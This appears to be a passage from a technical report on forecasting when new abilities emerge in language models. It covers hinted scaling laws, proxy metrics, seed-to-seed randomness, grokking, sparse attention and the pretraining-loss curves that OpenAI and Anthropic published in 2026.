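The most successful of these methods makes the test itself easier by degrees. In November 2026 a Stanford team, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models varying amounts of help and measured how their scores rose. The hint level, H, is zero for the original test and increases with the amount of help. They tried three kinds of hint:

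- **Truncation.** The prompt includes the beginning of a worked solution. At an H of 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- **Masking.** The prompt includes the whole solution with some words hidden at random. At an H of 0.3, the model sees 30% of the words.
- **Logit mixing.** A stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose each token as the weaker model writes.

The researchers removed the final answers from the solutions for truncation and masking, so that models couldn't simply copy them.

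Logit mixing works on the raw scores, or logits, that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

Mixed logit = model's logit + H × teacher's logit

Suppose only two tokens are plausible. The model's logit is 2 higher for the wrong token, and the teacher's is 3 higher for the right one. At temperature 1, the chance of choosing the right token is 12% with no hint, 38% when H is 0.5, and 73% when H is 1. H can go above 1, and at very high values the teacher alone effectively determines the answer. For GSM8K, the teacher was a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Its prompt contained the worked solution and an instruction to solve the problem another way.

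The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained by the same recipe with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Below 10²² FLOP, every Delphi model scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, too low to show a trend. When given half the words of each solution as a hint, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at every hint level, so the hints revealed differences that the original test couldn't detect.

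### Trading hints for compute

The team noticed that increasing the hint had much the same effect as increasing the compute, and put both into one formula:

Accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × s)

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁ × log₁₀C + β₂ × H + β₃)))

C is training compute, A is the highest score the curve can reach, B is the level from which the S-curve rises, and F is a floor below which the score cannot fall. Because the compute and hint terms are added inside the exponential, one unit of hint has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in compute, whatever the size of the model.

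Here is a made-up example in which β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, so that a full hint is worth three tenfold increases. The curve runs from 0% to 100%:

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10²¹ | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |
| 10²² | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 88% | 99% |

The smallest model with a full hint scores the same as the largest with none. A forecaster who has tested only the two smaller models can work out the effect of compute by comparing them at the same hint level, and the effect of a hint by comparing one model's scores at different hint levels. The forecaster can then use both effects to fill in the rest of the table, including the 27% at the bottom of the "no hint" column.

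This works only if the exchange rate stays the same. If β₁ were 2 with hints but 1.5 without them, and the smallest model still scored 0.1% unaided, the largest would score about 8% instead of 27%. The hinted results from small models might not reveal this.

The actual exchange rates were roughly constant. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to all the models and hint levels, its average error was 1.7 percentage points for logit mixing and a little over 3 for the other two kinds of hint. Separate curves for each model and hint level, which used many more constants, had errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points. With masking and truncation on Delphi, the rate departed most from a constant near the floor, where a forecaster has to rely on it being constant.

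### How far the hinted forecasts reached

For each forecast, the researchers fitted the formula to a family's smaller models and used it to predict the larger ones' scores without hints. They compared this with an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same small models' unaided scores:

| Forecast | True score | Error with hints | Error of the ordinary S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi on GSM8K, from models up to 10²⁰ FLOP to one with 10²³ | 25.9% | under 3 points | 13 points |
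| Qwen2.5 on AIME, from the two smallest models to the one with 32 billion parameters | 12% | 3.0 points | 88.2 points |
| Median across model families and tests | – | 4.3 points | 21 points |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. The ordinary curve predicted that the largest Qwen2.5 model would answer nearly every question correctly. Its prediction for Delphi was too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOP still left it 12 points too low.

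OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding performance across a compute gap of at most a thousandfold, and its small models could already solve the problems sometimes. This test is also harder than Meta's forecast for Llama 3, because the true score of 25.9% lies on the steep part of the curve.

The Delphi result, which used logit mixing, didn't depend on one lucky fit. The team repeated the forecast with nine different sets of smaller models, and the average error was 3.3 points. The worst error, 6.6 points, came when the largest model in the fit had 0.03% of the target's compute. The forecasts became stable when that share reached about 0.2%, twice the share used for the headline result.

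This accuracy required extra training. At every level of compute below the largest, the researchers averaged over three models trained with different random seeds. With only the original run at each level, the average error was 10.2 points, about three times the error with averaging. Small models take little compute to train, so a developer could do the repeated runs, but few existing model families include them.

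Truncation and masking need no teacher, so the team could use them more widely. The average of their two forecasts predicted the largest model's score better than the ordinary curve did in 17 of 19 comparisons. On Delphi, the average was more accurate than either forecast alone. Across a more than tenfold gap in compute, masking gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation gave forecasts that were much too high, so their errors partly cancelled. The errors may not cancel for another model family or test.

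All of these forecasts were retrospective, since the large models already existed. The researchers used only the smaller models to fit the constants, but they chose the formula after seeing how hints affected whole model families, including the largest models.

### What makes a hint informative

Making a test easier isn't enough. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried a fourth hint as a control, which gave the model the right answer with probability H and otherwise let it answer as usual. If a is the model's original accuracy, its new accuracy is:

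Accuracy = H + (1 − H) × a

Two models that originally score zero will both score 50% when H is 0.5, even if one is far closer to solving the problems. The forecasts were very poor, as expected. The researchers proved that any hint whose effect depends only on the original score has this problem, because it can't add information that the original scores lacked. A useful hint has to help a model more if it is close to solving the problems.

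They also treated repeated attempts as a kind of hint, with each doubling of the number of attempts adding one unit to H. This generally did better than the ordinary curve but worse than the average of truncation and masking. Repeated attempts can only reveal successes that a model might have had anyway, while a partial solution lets the model show that it can do the remaining steps.

The two-step method of forecasting through loss failed on Delphi. Loss on the worked solutions improved with compute, but the small models all scored too close to zero to fit the second step, which converts loss into a score. The forecasts stayed close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Adding stronger models from other developers fixed the second step, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in the score. A developer building the strongest model in the world couldn't use this fix,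 because there would be no stronger models to add.

Hints can also give misleading results. When the team tried logit mixing on Qwen2.5, the smaller models outscored the larger ones at some hint levels. A small model's logits tend to be close together, so the teacher's logits easily outweigh them, while a larger model is more confident in its own mistakes. When the teacher and the model disagreed about the next token at an H of 1, the teacher's choice ranked first 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The same H was in effect a stronger hint for the weaker model. Rescaling the teacher's logits mostly fixed this and reduced the forecast error for the largest model from 6.4 points to 4.8, but the researchers devised the correction after seeing the problem.

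Hints also reduce the number of attempts needed to compare weak models. The team took seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME and established their true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. One attempt per problem with a truncated solution as a hint ranked the models about as accurately as five attempts without hints. For models near zero, this takes less compute than the repeated sampling that PassUntil relies on, but it gives only their order, not their pass rates.

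### Reading a solution instead of writing one

The proxy metrics that Patel and colleagues published in May 2026 also rely on worked solutions, but the model only reads them and doesn't have to produce an answer. These metrics work well for choosing training data. Using a public collection of models trained on 25 datasets, the team tried to predict which datasets would produce the best billion-parameter models, based only on models with 4 to 90 million parameters. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models' results correctly identified the better one. Their best metric measured how often the next token in the expert's solution was among the model's top five guesses, with more weight on common tokens. It was right for more than 85% of pairs, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Matching that accuracy with small models' ordinary test scores took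 roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

Choosing the better of two datasets is easier than predicting a score, because any error that affects both equally cancels out, but it doesn't show when models will begin to pass a test. On difficult reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated their measures along a single training run to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of the range over which each measure moved. They were predicting the measures, not how many problems the model would solve. Their forecasts of accuracy, over 18 times as much training, were for easier multiple-choice tests.

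Van Adrichem and colleagues found reason for caution about the simplest version of this approach, which ranks models by their average loss on worked solutions. The ranking only loosely matched the true order of their seven weak AIME models, and it was no better than chance for a similar set of models on a harder test. Patel and colleagues' measures are more refined, but nobody has shown that these measures can predict when a score will rise above zero.

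### False alarms and missing solutions

Most of these tests started from a jump that researchers had already observed. *Observational Scaling Laws* used BIG-Bench tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities. Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which the larger OpenLLaMA models were known to improve. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main comparison any combination of model family and test on which every model scored zero, reasoning that predicting zero is trivial. But a developer who has seen only zeros doesn't know whether the next model will also score zero, and the excluded cases would reveal whether a method predicts jumps that don't happen.

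Suppose small models score zero on 100 tasks, and the next model will make real progress on ten of them. A method that flags nine of those ten and a fifth of the other 90 will produce 27 warnings, 18 of them false. A developer needs to know how common false alarms are to decide whether to act on a warning, but tests on known jumps measure only how many real jumps the method catches.

The methods also need different materials, and have reached very different distances:

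| Method | What the forecaster needs | Longest reach tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ability axes | Many public models, plus the larger model's scores on other tests | About 450 times the compute, given those scores |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples for the task | 4.3 times the compute |
| Splitting by difficulty | Multiple-choice questions and models close to the jump | Models beyond a known jump |
| Hints | Worked solutions or a teacher, and ideally several runs at each size | More than 1,000 times the compute |
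| Proxy metrics | Worked solutions | 18 times the training, within one run |

All of them start from a named task with a way of marking answers, so none can make a discovery forecast, as defined in the four levels of prediction. The need for worked solutions is another obstacle at the frontier. GSM8K comes with solutions, but for AIME the researchers had to generate them with much stronger models than the ones they were testing. They did the same for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions, but used only 176 of them, partly because they needed questions for which they could generate a correct solution. A developer whose next model will be the strongest in existence would have to get solutions from human experts instead.

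Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending hints to agents by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they haven't tried it. They estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack test costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so a method that needs fewer attempts would be valuable. If no model can yet carry out an attack, a person would have to complete it first so that there is a successful attempt to replay.

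## Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that some abilities might really appear abruptly because of how models learn. If so, the jump should remain under a smoother metric. Several teams have reported such jumps, mostly in networks small enough to train many times.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured progress by pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and gave the copies twelve tests. On eight tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, GSM8K's maths word problems,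 a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. On these, models of all three sizes did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb.

Scores climbed gradually after the bend in the curve, unlike GPT-3's sudden jump on addition. The multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain the bend, because one of the eight smoother tests uses a format similar to MMLU's. Du and colleagues think the bend appears because the four late tests are harder.

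They also rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the average probability of the right answer and the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability of the right answer stayed at chance until about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but this doesn't show gradual progress, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the subject. For example, with four options and right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, even though it also ignores the question.

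Du and colleagues therefore disregard any improvement that leaves the score above 0.75. This is slightly too strict, since a model that is always certain but right only 40% of the time would score 1.2. But such a model would give the right answer an average probability of 40%, and Du's models showed no such rise in that probability before the threshold.

The same reasoning weakens the LaMDA test, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculated that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks, so the smaller models' smooth improvement may have been better hedging. The calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from one implausibly low value.

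Wu and Lo's results suggest that the flat stretch on MMLU may instead have occurred because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others, whichever of these metrics is used.

### What the threshold is worth to a forecaster

Du and colleagues describe the pattern with a formula:

Score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as loss falls. A developer who knows η can use a scaling law to find the model size that reaches it. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, for example, a loss of 2.2 corresponds to about 2.7 billion parameters and a loss of 2.0 to about 9.6 billion, so an error of 0.2 in the threshold would make the predicted size wrong by a factor of 3.5.

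η is hard to find in advance. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on the four late tests. A forecaster with only those results might have predicted the larger models' loss very accurately without any reason to think that a loss of 2.2 mattered.

The four thresholds were close together, but this is only limited evidence that other tests would have a similar threshold, because two of the four tests are the same maths problems in different languages and the other two are both exams. The threshold also depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens, so another developer can't simply reuse 2.2. Du and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee such abilities by extending the trend from models with higher loss. Snell and colleagues use fine-tuning to try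 to locate the threshold early.

### Hundreds of runs at the same size

Most scaling studies, including this one, train one model for each combination of size and data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers at each size from 200 random seeds on addition and 250 on counting. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. To make addition easier, the models wrote the answer backwards and had markers to help line up the digits. The counting models were trained on sequences of length up to 30, such as 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, and tested on producing sequences of length 60.

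At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that handled the longer problems and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score both rose gradually. But the most common score jumped when the successful cluster became the larger one. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably see the same jump.

To check whether exact match had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score. They took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over all the answers. The addition runs still fell into two clusters, though the failed counting runs were more spread out. Their score is strict, and even a continuous score can exaggerate a gap, but they chose it because errors on single tokens are rare and averaging over every token would hide them.

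At the smallest sizes every run failed, so there was only one cluster. Counting models with a single layer never managed the longer sequences, however wide they were, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on. Successful addition runs appeared suddenly at three layers, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. So these abilities do seem to require a minimum model size, but it is smaller than the size at which a typical run shows them.

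Random variation can also explain why some scores get worse with size. In counting tests, the average score fell and then rose as models became wider. The successful runs improved throughout, and the average fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

### Eighty restarts of a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then continued training it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different seeds.

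When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the restarted models scored close to zero because they didn't respond with one of the answer letters. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. A larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently reached that level with the 10% mixture.

The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, which is a smooth metric. A statistical test gave a probability below 0.001 that a single-peaked distribution would look so divided by chance. The loss on the training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs.

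This is good evidence that the scoring rule doesn't cause the split, but the ability is modest, since guessing alone would score 25%. The clusters differ mainly in whether a model had relearned to answer in the right format, not in whether it knew any law or medicine.

More scale doesn't always remove the variation. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler, wrong rule of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question starts with "Does", but the simpler rule produces one that starts with "Doesn't". Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, apparently applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the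 wrong rule.

### Forecasting from one run per size

The clusters stayed separate under a continuous score, so the mirage argument doesn't explain every jump. The results also don't fit the 2022 picture of an ability that is absent below some size and present above it, because at many sizes some runs have the ability and others don't.

Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores zero, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs would rise in a straight line, from 9% to 81%. A developer who trained one model at each size would have a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump between two neighboring sizes, and a 41% chance of seeing the ability appear and then vanish at a larger size.

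Even a forecaster who knew these chances exactly could not say what the next run would score. At the fourth size, the average score is 63%, but no run would score 63%. The useful forecast is a 70% chance of scoring about 90% and a 30% chance of scoring about zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend predicting both how likely a run is to succeed and how well a successful run will perform.

Estimating that probability requires more training runs, not more samples from an existing model. If ten small runs all fail, the true chance of success at that size could still be as high as 26%. A score of zero on a short test leaves the same kind of uncertainty, but here each extra observation requires a whole training run. Repeating the small runs can still be worthwhile, as it was for van Adrichem and colleagues' hinted forecasts.

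Ordinary pretraining may be less erratic than the addition and counting experiments suggest. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family of open models, which gave ten seeds at each of five sizes. It compared the runs' test scores, internal representations and parameters, and concluded that language modelling is "largely stable", with some exceptions. Seeds could still differ greatly on a few skills, but the result suggests that most of what a model learns doesn't depend on the seed.

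### Slow progress behind a flat curve

Abrupt improvements also occur within a single training run. For example, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022) trained networks on the kind of odd-or-even problem that Michaud and colleagues later used. In one version, the network has to find which three of 50 bits to add up, out of 19,600 possible sets.

The error rate and the loss barely changed for most of training, then both dropped suddenly. Loss is a smooth metric, so switching to it from the error rate did not remove the jump. Barak and colleagues proved that, in an idealised network, the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of training, when guessing gives 50%.

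Each training step changed the weights on the three relevant bits slightly more than those on the other bits, and these small differences accumulated until the network could use them. The networks weren't just trying combinations until one worked, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and no network did in a million trials. The time the accumulation took depended heavily on the random starting weights and much less on the order of the examples.

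Grokking, another kind of delayed jump, is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised its training data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition that wraps round at 113, as a clock does at 12, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right, but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data.

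By taking the finished network apart, the researchers found that it treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds angles. The score it gives to a possible answer c for the sum a + b is approximately:

Score(c) ≈ Σ α × cos(2πk × (a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over five values of k, each with its own weight α. Every cosine reaches its maximum when c is the right answer, so the five terms add up there and partly cancel at every other value of c.

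Nanda and colleagues used this to build two measures of progress. Restricted loss keeps only the five waves in the network's output and checks how well they work alone. Excluded loss removes the five waves and checks how well the network still does on its training examples, which shows how much it relies on memory. The measures split the training into three phases:

| Passes through the data | Performance on new sums | What the internal measures show |
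|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Poor | The network memorises its examples and doesn't use the five waves |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still poor | The waves start to work, and the network relies less on memory |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Improves suddenly | The network loses what it had memorised |

The clean-up happens because weight decay constantly pushes the parameters towards smaller values, which favours the angle method over the bulkier memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

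### Measures found after the event

Restricted loss partly meets the critics' challenge, because it improves gradually before the visible jump. But nobody could have calculated it at the time, because it requires the five values of k from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the model. The hindsight objection therefore applies to internal measures too.

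Understanding a mechanism can still lead to new predictions. The review describes a later theory in which a memorising mechanism competes with a general one, and the outcome depends on how efficiently each uses the network's parameters. The theory predicted that networks could also lose their ability to generalise, or gain only part of it, and experiments confirmed both effects.

Some measures don't require knowing the solution. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew steadily during the plateau and distinguished real learning from training on noise. This works when a network has one hidden rule to learn, but a language model learns thousands of things at once, so its weights would change whether or not a particular ability was developing.

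*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) describes a more general method, which breaks changes in loss into separate parts and groups the examples whose losses change in similar ways. In models of arithmetic and of English, the method revealed sudden breakthroughs that the smooth overall loss had concealed, much as one would expect from Michaud and colleagues' theory of quanta. Researchers don't need to name a skill beforehand to find it this way, but the method doesn't forecast breakthroughs, because it detects them from changes that have already occurred.

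### Learning which tokens matter

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 trace abrupt learning to attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights. Many skills need a sparse pattern, with nearly all the weight on a few relevant tokens, but training usually starts with the weight spread almost evenly.

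Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out why this should cause a plateau. In their simplest model, only one item in a long sequence matters, and the model has to learn both where to look and what to do with what it finds. At first the relevant item gets very little weight, so the model learns what to do with it very slowly. As it improves, looking in the right place helps more, and better attention in turn speeds up the rest of the learning. This feedback turns slow progress into a sudden drop in loss. The length of the plateau is roughly:

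Plateau ∝ T × √d / B

T is the length of the sequence, d is the number of values that describe each item, and B is the number of times the relevant item appears. The plateau lasts twice as long if the sequence length doubles, and half as long if the item appears twice instead of once. In real transformers, the plateau's length still followed power laws in these quantities, but the exponents changed with the task, the architecture and the training algorithm. On a task that required looking up one pair among many, doubling the number of pairs made the plateau nearly five times as long.

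These laws are closer to a forecast of when a jump will happen than the internal measures are, because they relate its timing to features of the data that researchers know in advance. But Zucchet and colleagues fitted them to plateaus they had already measured, and a forecaster would need new exponents for each new setting.

Attention also improves before the score does. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. While the loss was nearly flat, the share of attention on the right numbers was already rising. The plateau became shorter when they strengthened attention to those numbers and longer when they weakened it. Starting the network with the right attention weights removed the plateau, but starting it with trained versions of its other main parts did not.

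During the plateau, the network also tended to repeat the same output, and its internal representations of different tokens became nearly identical. Both signs faded before the loss dropped, and researchers can measure them without knowing the solution. Gopalani and Hu saw the same signs early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, another open family of language models. But those were general features of early training, and a developer couldn't use them to predict which ability was coming.

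### Sudden skills in the Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same process in language models trained on ordinary text. They examined ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to copy the last item of a repeated string of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

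*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion essay, reports a jump in the probability of the correct next token, a score that involves no threshold. In one run of a 410-million-parameter model, this probability stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between two saved copies of the model 1,000 steps apart, less than 1% of the run.

Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns from the model just after the jump into the model just before it. Replacing only the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the lack of these patterns limited the earlier model's performance.

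However, the researchers used a single prompt for each task, partly because the jump came at different times for different prompts within the same task. An average over hundreds of prompts could therefore rise more gradually, just as an average over many tasks does.

To find out what makes a pattern hard to learn, the team also trained transformers on artificial problems. In one, each output bit depended on a chosen set of input bits. Models could learn any such rule with 8 input bits, but with 32 they almost never learned one within 10,000 steps unless it used a single bit or all of them. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers nudged attention towards the right bits.

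More attention heads generally helped. The companion essay compares heads to lottery tickets, because a larger model has more of them and one is therefore more likely to hit on the right pattern. Barak and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about this comparison, since their networks did not learn by random search and widening them brought diminishing returns. Most of those networks had no attention heads, though, so each finding may be right for the networks it covers.

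### From small networks to large ones

The experiments with the clearest mechanisms use the smallest models. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters and that the skills were elementary. Copying was already reliable at 160 million parameters. Larger models might show the same randomness on harder skills that they can only just learn, or the randomness might fade as models grow. These runs aren't enough to tell which.

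Results from Du and colleagues' much larger models give some reason to expect less randomness in benchmark scores. Models of different sizes began to improve on MMLU at about the same loss, which would be unlikely if each run's success depended on luck. Yet according to the companion essay, Pythia runs of the same size reached similar losses but had very different skills. The most likely explanation is that MMLU averages over thousands of questions, while the Pythia experiments used single prompts. The Pythia experiments are therefore the closer comparison for a developer worried about one particular ability.

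Grokking probably carries over least well to pretraining. It depends on a network memorising a small set of examples through thousands of repetitions, whereas 93.4% of the documents in Du and colleagues' training data appeared only once. The sudden drops in training loss that Baherwani and colleagues study are a separate phenomenon and a closer match to pretraining. But Zucchet and colleagues point out that most reported jumps in large models appear as training compute increases, which combines larger models with longer training. An explanation of jumps during one training run may not explain jumps between model sizes.

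The restarted Qwen models fill only part of this gap. All 80 inherited the same lower layers, so they probably differed less than 80 independently trained models would. But erasing the upper layers of a finished model and retraining it on limited data could cause failures that ordinary pretraining would avoid. A direct test would require training a large model from scratch many times, which Zhao and colleagues consider too expensive.

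## What pretraining loss has foretold about the newest models

Nobody trains the largest models dozens of times to measure how much results vary by chance. But in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their main models over more than three years, which outsiders had never seen. Loss is a smooth metric with no pass threshold, and many forecasts of test scores already start from it. If a smooth metric were enough to make new abilities predictable, loss should have predicted well what the newest models can do.

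### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published first, on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from training it to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. He wants developers to track log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss.

OpenAI measures this loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The web notes *GPT 4.5* quote a member of OpenAI's staff on how much the company relies on this test: "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

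The news site overfeed.news, in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), lists the main figures. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the true next token:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the true token | What OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
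| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | "Further transformative capabilities", which OpenAI expects but doesn't name |

The model with a loss of 0.76, which can produce new mathematics, typically gives the actual next token a probability about ten percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 does. These small gains multiply over a long text, so a typical passage of 1,000 tokens is about 10¹⁰⁰ times as probable under that model as under GPT-3.5.

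Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that AI companies set common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

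### What anyone had said beforehand

OpenAI matched the first three losses in the table to abilities after training the models. It forecast GPT-4's loss and coding scores in advance, but not what else a model with a loss of 0.91 could do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reproduces his remark. Such a broad claim is hard to prove, but one dated forecast pairing a loss of about 0.76 with new mathematics would refute it. OpenAI's staff seem not to have thought they could make such forecasts. *GPT 4.5* quotes one of them as saying that researchers can predict the loss, and that a lower loss brings more intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious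 ways".

Forecasters lacked a link function to convert loss into a score for groundbreaking mathematics. Meta could convert the loss of its largest Llama 3 model into a score on science questions because its smaller models had already scored well above chance on them. No earlier model had produced groundbreaking mathematics, so even in a complete record of losses down to 0.80, every loss would have been paired with a score of zero. Du and colleagues had the same problem with much easier tests, and found the loss threshold for those only by training models past it.

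OpenAI stated its expectation for models with a pretraining loss of 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but it named no ability, test or margin of error, so almost any impressive result from a model in that range would seem to confirm it. Someone could make the same prediction without using loss, simply by guessing that the next generation of models will do something new. OpenAI could turn this into a proper forecast by publishing a list of tasks that every current model fails and the share it expects a model with a loss of 0.69 to complete.

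### A change of pace

The loss itself also began to fall unexpectedly fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plotted OpenAI's figures for 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model.

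Extending the first line from February to November 2026 would have led to an expected fall in loss of a little under 0.02. On the second line, loss fell by about 0.12. That error of 0.10 is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The choice of line also matters a great deal for OpenAI's expectation of further abilities, because going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one.

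This is a failure to predict loss from dates, which is harder than predicting it from compute because a scaling law doesn't specify when a company will use more compute or change its methods. OpenAI may well have forecast the loss of each 2026 model accurately before training it, as it did for GPT-4. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates. Only a chart like that could show whether the old scaling law still holds.

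Steady growth in compute can't easily explain the bend, because it would make the curve flatten. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by about 11%. Starting from 0.99, three such increases would lower it by 0.11, then 0.10, then 0.09. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute, though this figure is rough because the exponent comes from ordinary text and the formula sets no lower limit on loss. So OpenAI must have increased compute unusually fast in 2026, improved its methods, or both.

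In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks it was both. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem and, in about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research to a model code-named Spud, with spare compute for larger runs over the following months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim certainty but considers this the leading explanation.

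The forecast depends on which explanation is right. If OpenAI was catching up, the fast decline should slow once it has used the backlog of ideas and spare compute. If AI is speeding up the research, the decline could continue or get steeper. Pachocki thinks another sharp change is possible, since fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027.

Better methods seem to account for much of the improvement in Anthropic's models. Hamza Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable models of their time. That is at most about 2.6 times the compute Meta used to pretrain its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. With the 2020 exponent, this much extra compute should reduce loss by only about 5%, so anyone forecasting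 the 2026 models from compute and an old scaling law would have greatly underestimated them.

### Whether the bend is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text.

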